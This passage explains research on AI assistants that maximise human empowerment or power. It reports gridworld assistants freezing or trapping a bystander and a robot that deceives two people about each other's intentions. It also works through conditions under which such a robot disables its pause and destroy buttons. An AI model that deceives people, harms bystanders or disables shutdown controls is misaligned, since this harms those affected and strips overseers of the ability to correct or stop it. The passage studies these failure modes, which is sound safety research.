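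| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stopped on the bystander's goal. Others left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. The goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander whenever they came near the user, probably because their movements interfered with its plan. The empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze them, perhaps because its calculation already treated the bystander's moves as random.

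Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 grids where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward. A sum lets one person's gain make up for any loss to the other. The formula for $P(s)$ is meant to prevent this, but nobody has yet tested it in these grids.

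### The goal list and the human model

The power-maximising robot doesn't need to know what the human wants, but someone has to decide which goals the human might have. Heitzig and Potham point out that some goals come in many more variations than others, which distorts the sum. In the corridor example, opening either door fully gives a power of −0.30 bits. If the designer replaces "fetch the records" with three goals, for a red, a blue and a green folder in the same room, opening that door gives a power of 1.28 bits. With $\beta_r=5$, the robot would choose it 243 times as often as the casualty's door. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot that maximises capability could exploit the choice of goals itself.

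One remedy is to make every state a goal, but then the result depends on how finely the robot's world model divides up the states. Another is to weight each goal by how likely the robot thinks the human is to have it, and to update the weights as the human acts. This approach would fall between the power-maximising robot and an assistance game, and would share some of the assistance game's risks of misjudging the human.

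Heitzig and Potham worry about "wishful thinking", in which a robot comes to rely on a convenient but inaccurate picture of people. If a robot takes the human's reliability $\beta$ to be 5 when it is really 2, it will offer 147 options instead of 6. The human will then pick the right one 5 per cent of the time, and their power will be −1.55 bits instead of 1.09.

Even with an accurate model, the robot may have a reason to deceive. In an example from the 2025 paper by Heitzig and Potham, two people each have one goal and can cooperate or defect. The table gives a person's chance of attaining their own goal.

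| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| Defect | 1 | 1/6 |

Each person does best to cooperate if they expect the other to defect, and to defect if they expect the other to cooperate. If both have correct beliefs, they settle on an outcome where one always succeeds and the other succeeds only a third of the time. If the robot can convince each that the other will defect, both cooperate and each succeeds three quarters of the time. With $\zeta=2$ and $\xi=1$, this deception raises their combined power from −3.3 to −1.8 bits. The power formula, like the search mission's reward, has no term for whether people are told the truth. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the robot for differences between what people believe about each other and what its own model predicts.

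The robot can also be paternalistic. Suppose a person who can currently attain about 100 goals wants to have a pill that would put them in a permanent coma. With the parameters in the 2025 paper, the robot provides the pill only if the chance that the person will take it is below about one in a million per step.

### Pause and destroy buttons

A robot that increases human power has a reason to stay switched on. Heitzig and Potham study a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Let $d$ be the number of extra goals the human can attain with its help, and suppose that having a working button counts as one more. The robot expects the human to pause it with probability $p$ per step and to destroy it with probability $q$. When the human can attain many goals either way, the robot prefers an enabled pause button to no buttons if

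$$p\,\gamma_r\, d<1$$

The left side is roughly the loss it expects from being paused, and the right side is the gain from having the button. It will enable the destroy button as well only if

$$q\,\gamma_r\,\big(1+d\,(1-\gamma_r p)\big)<1-\gamma_r$$

which is much harder to satisfy, because destruction is permanent. In their numerical example, the human can attain 100 goals with the robot and 90 without it, and $\gamma_r=0.99$. The robot then leaves the pause button enabled if $p$ is below about 9 per cent. By the formula, with $p$ at 5 per cent, it would enable the destroy button only if $q$ were below about 0.1 per cent.

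Both conditions become stricter as $d$ grows. A robot that adds 50 goals, or wrongly thinks it does, will disable its pause button if it expects people to press the button more than 2 per cent of the time. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, this one expects people to press the buttons at fixed rates, so it cannot learn from a press whether it is doing harm.

Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume that it might break down, or become corrupted and start to reduce human power. The risk of a breakdown would give it a reason to leave people able to manage without it. The risk of corruption would probably also make a working destroy button more valuable, but Heitzig and Potham have not calculated by how much.
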